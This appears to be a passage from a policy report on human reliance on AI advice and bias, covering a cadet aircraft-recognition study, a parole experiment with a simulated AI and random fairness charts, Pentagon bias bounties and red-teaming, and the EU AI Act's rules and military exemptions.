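The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of the rounds. These figures probably overstate how much they distrusted the AI, because the calculation seems to include many people whose first answer already agreed with it. The number of rounds counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. Rejecting correct advice can still be deadly. According to the study, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

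Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers told them that the adviser had undergone extensive testing under those conditions, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The description made almost no difference for the public. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description did not indicate which advice was correct. Soldiers who learn to trust tested systems may therefore trust a system more after an audit, even if the auditors tested it for a different use.

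The task was to recognize aircraft, so the study can't show whether soldiers check advice about some groups of people more carefully than advice about others. The study also surveyed cadets rather than officers in combat, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, did compare groups. They asked 48 Americans, none of them experts, to grant or deny parole in cases adapted from the COMPAS data. The researchers assigned each criminal history equally to Black and white men and women, so that differences in criminal records could not explain a gap between groups. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart supposedly showing how biased the AI was. The AI was simulated, its advice was right half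 the time, and the charts contained random numbers.

A false positive in this study means denying parole to someone who did not reoffend. The third column of the table gives the participants' average racial gap in false positive rates. The last column gives the average gap calculated for unbiased people who decide each case by tossing a coin.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Participants' average gap | Average gap from coin tosses |
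|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 39.6 points | 37.5 points |
| With AI advice | 16 | 19.8 points | 27.3 points |
| With AI advice and a chart | 32 | 17.0 points | 19.6 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But this gap narrowed mostly with plain advice, before participants saw any chart, and chance could explain much of the narrowing. A participant deciding alone saw only two people of each race who did not reoffend, so one unlucky decision could create a gap of 50 points. With 32 decisions, there were eight such people of each race, so luck was more likely to even out. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. But the coin-toss figures are close enough to the results that chance may still explain much of the narrowing. An experiment with the same number of decisions in each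 condition would help to show whether it does.

The charts had little effect on how much people relied on the AI. Participants agreed with it 59% of the time without charts and 57% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy stayed near 60% in every condition, and participants found the version with charts the hardest to use.

### What governments test for

The Pentagon has invited outsiders to look for bias in AI, but in uses that resemble civilian ones. In January 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office opened a "bias bounty" that offered the public money for finding biased behaviour in chatbots. A year later it announced the results of a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarizing medical notes and giving medical advice,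 and reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. Those results could help a military hospital, but neither exercise tested whether software can distinguish fighters from civilians.

American policy has also used "bias" in more than one sense. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles committed it to minimizing unintended bias in AI. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, rejected models with ideological "tuning" and called for objectivity benchmarks when buying models. As Mao and Zhao's immigration experiment showed, a benchmark of what a model writes would not necessarily measure how it treats people.

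International texts also address the user. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. The declaration urges states to train personnel to understand a system's limits and so reduce the risk of relying on it too much. A draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 called for measures against the same risk. Neither passage requires anyone to measure whether overreliance harms one group of civilians more than another.

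The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further for borders. It classes several uses as high-risk, including lie detectors, risk assessments of travellers, tools that help officials examine asylum and visa applications, and software that identifies people. Software that only verifies travel documents is exempt. Credit scoring is also high-risk, and Jafta and colleagues point out that developers of high-risk systems must take steps to identify, prevent and reduce possible biases. The Act also requires the data to reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system, so a developer could not satisfy the rules for a border system with data from a bank alone. The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups.

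The EU AI Act gives border agencies some exemptions. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this requirement at borders if it would be disproportionate. Border agencies also register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

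The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It could therefore require a company to check its person-detection software for bias before selling it to a border agency for identifying travellers, but not before selling the same software to an army for finding targets.
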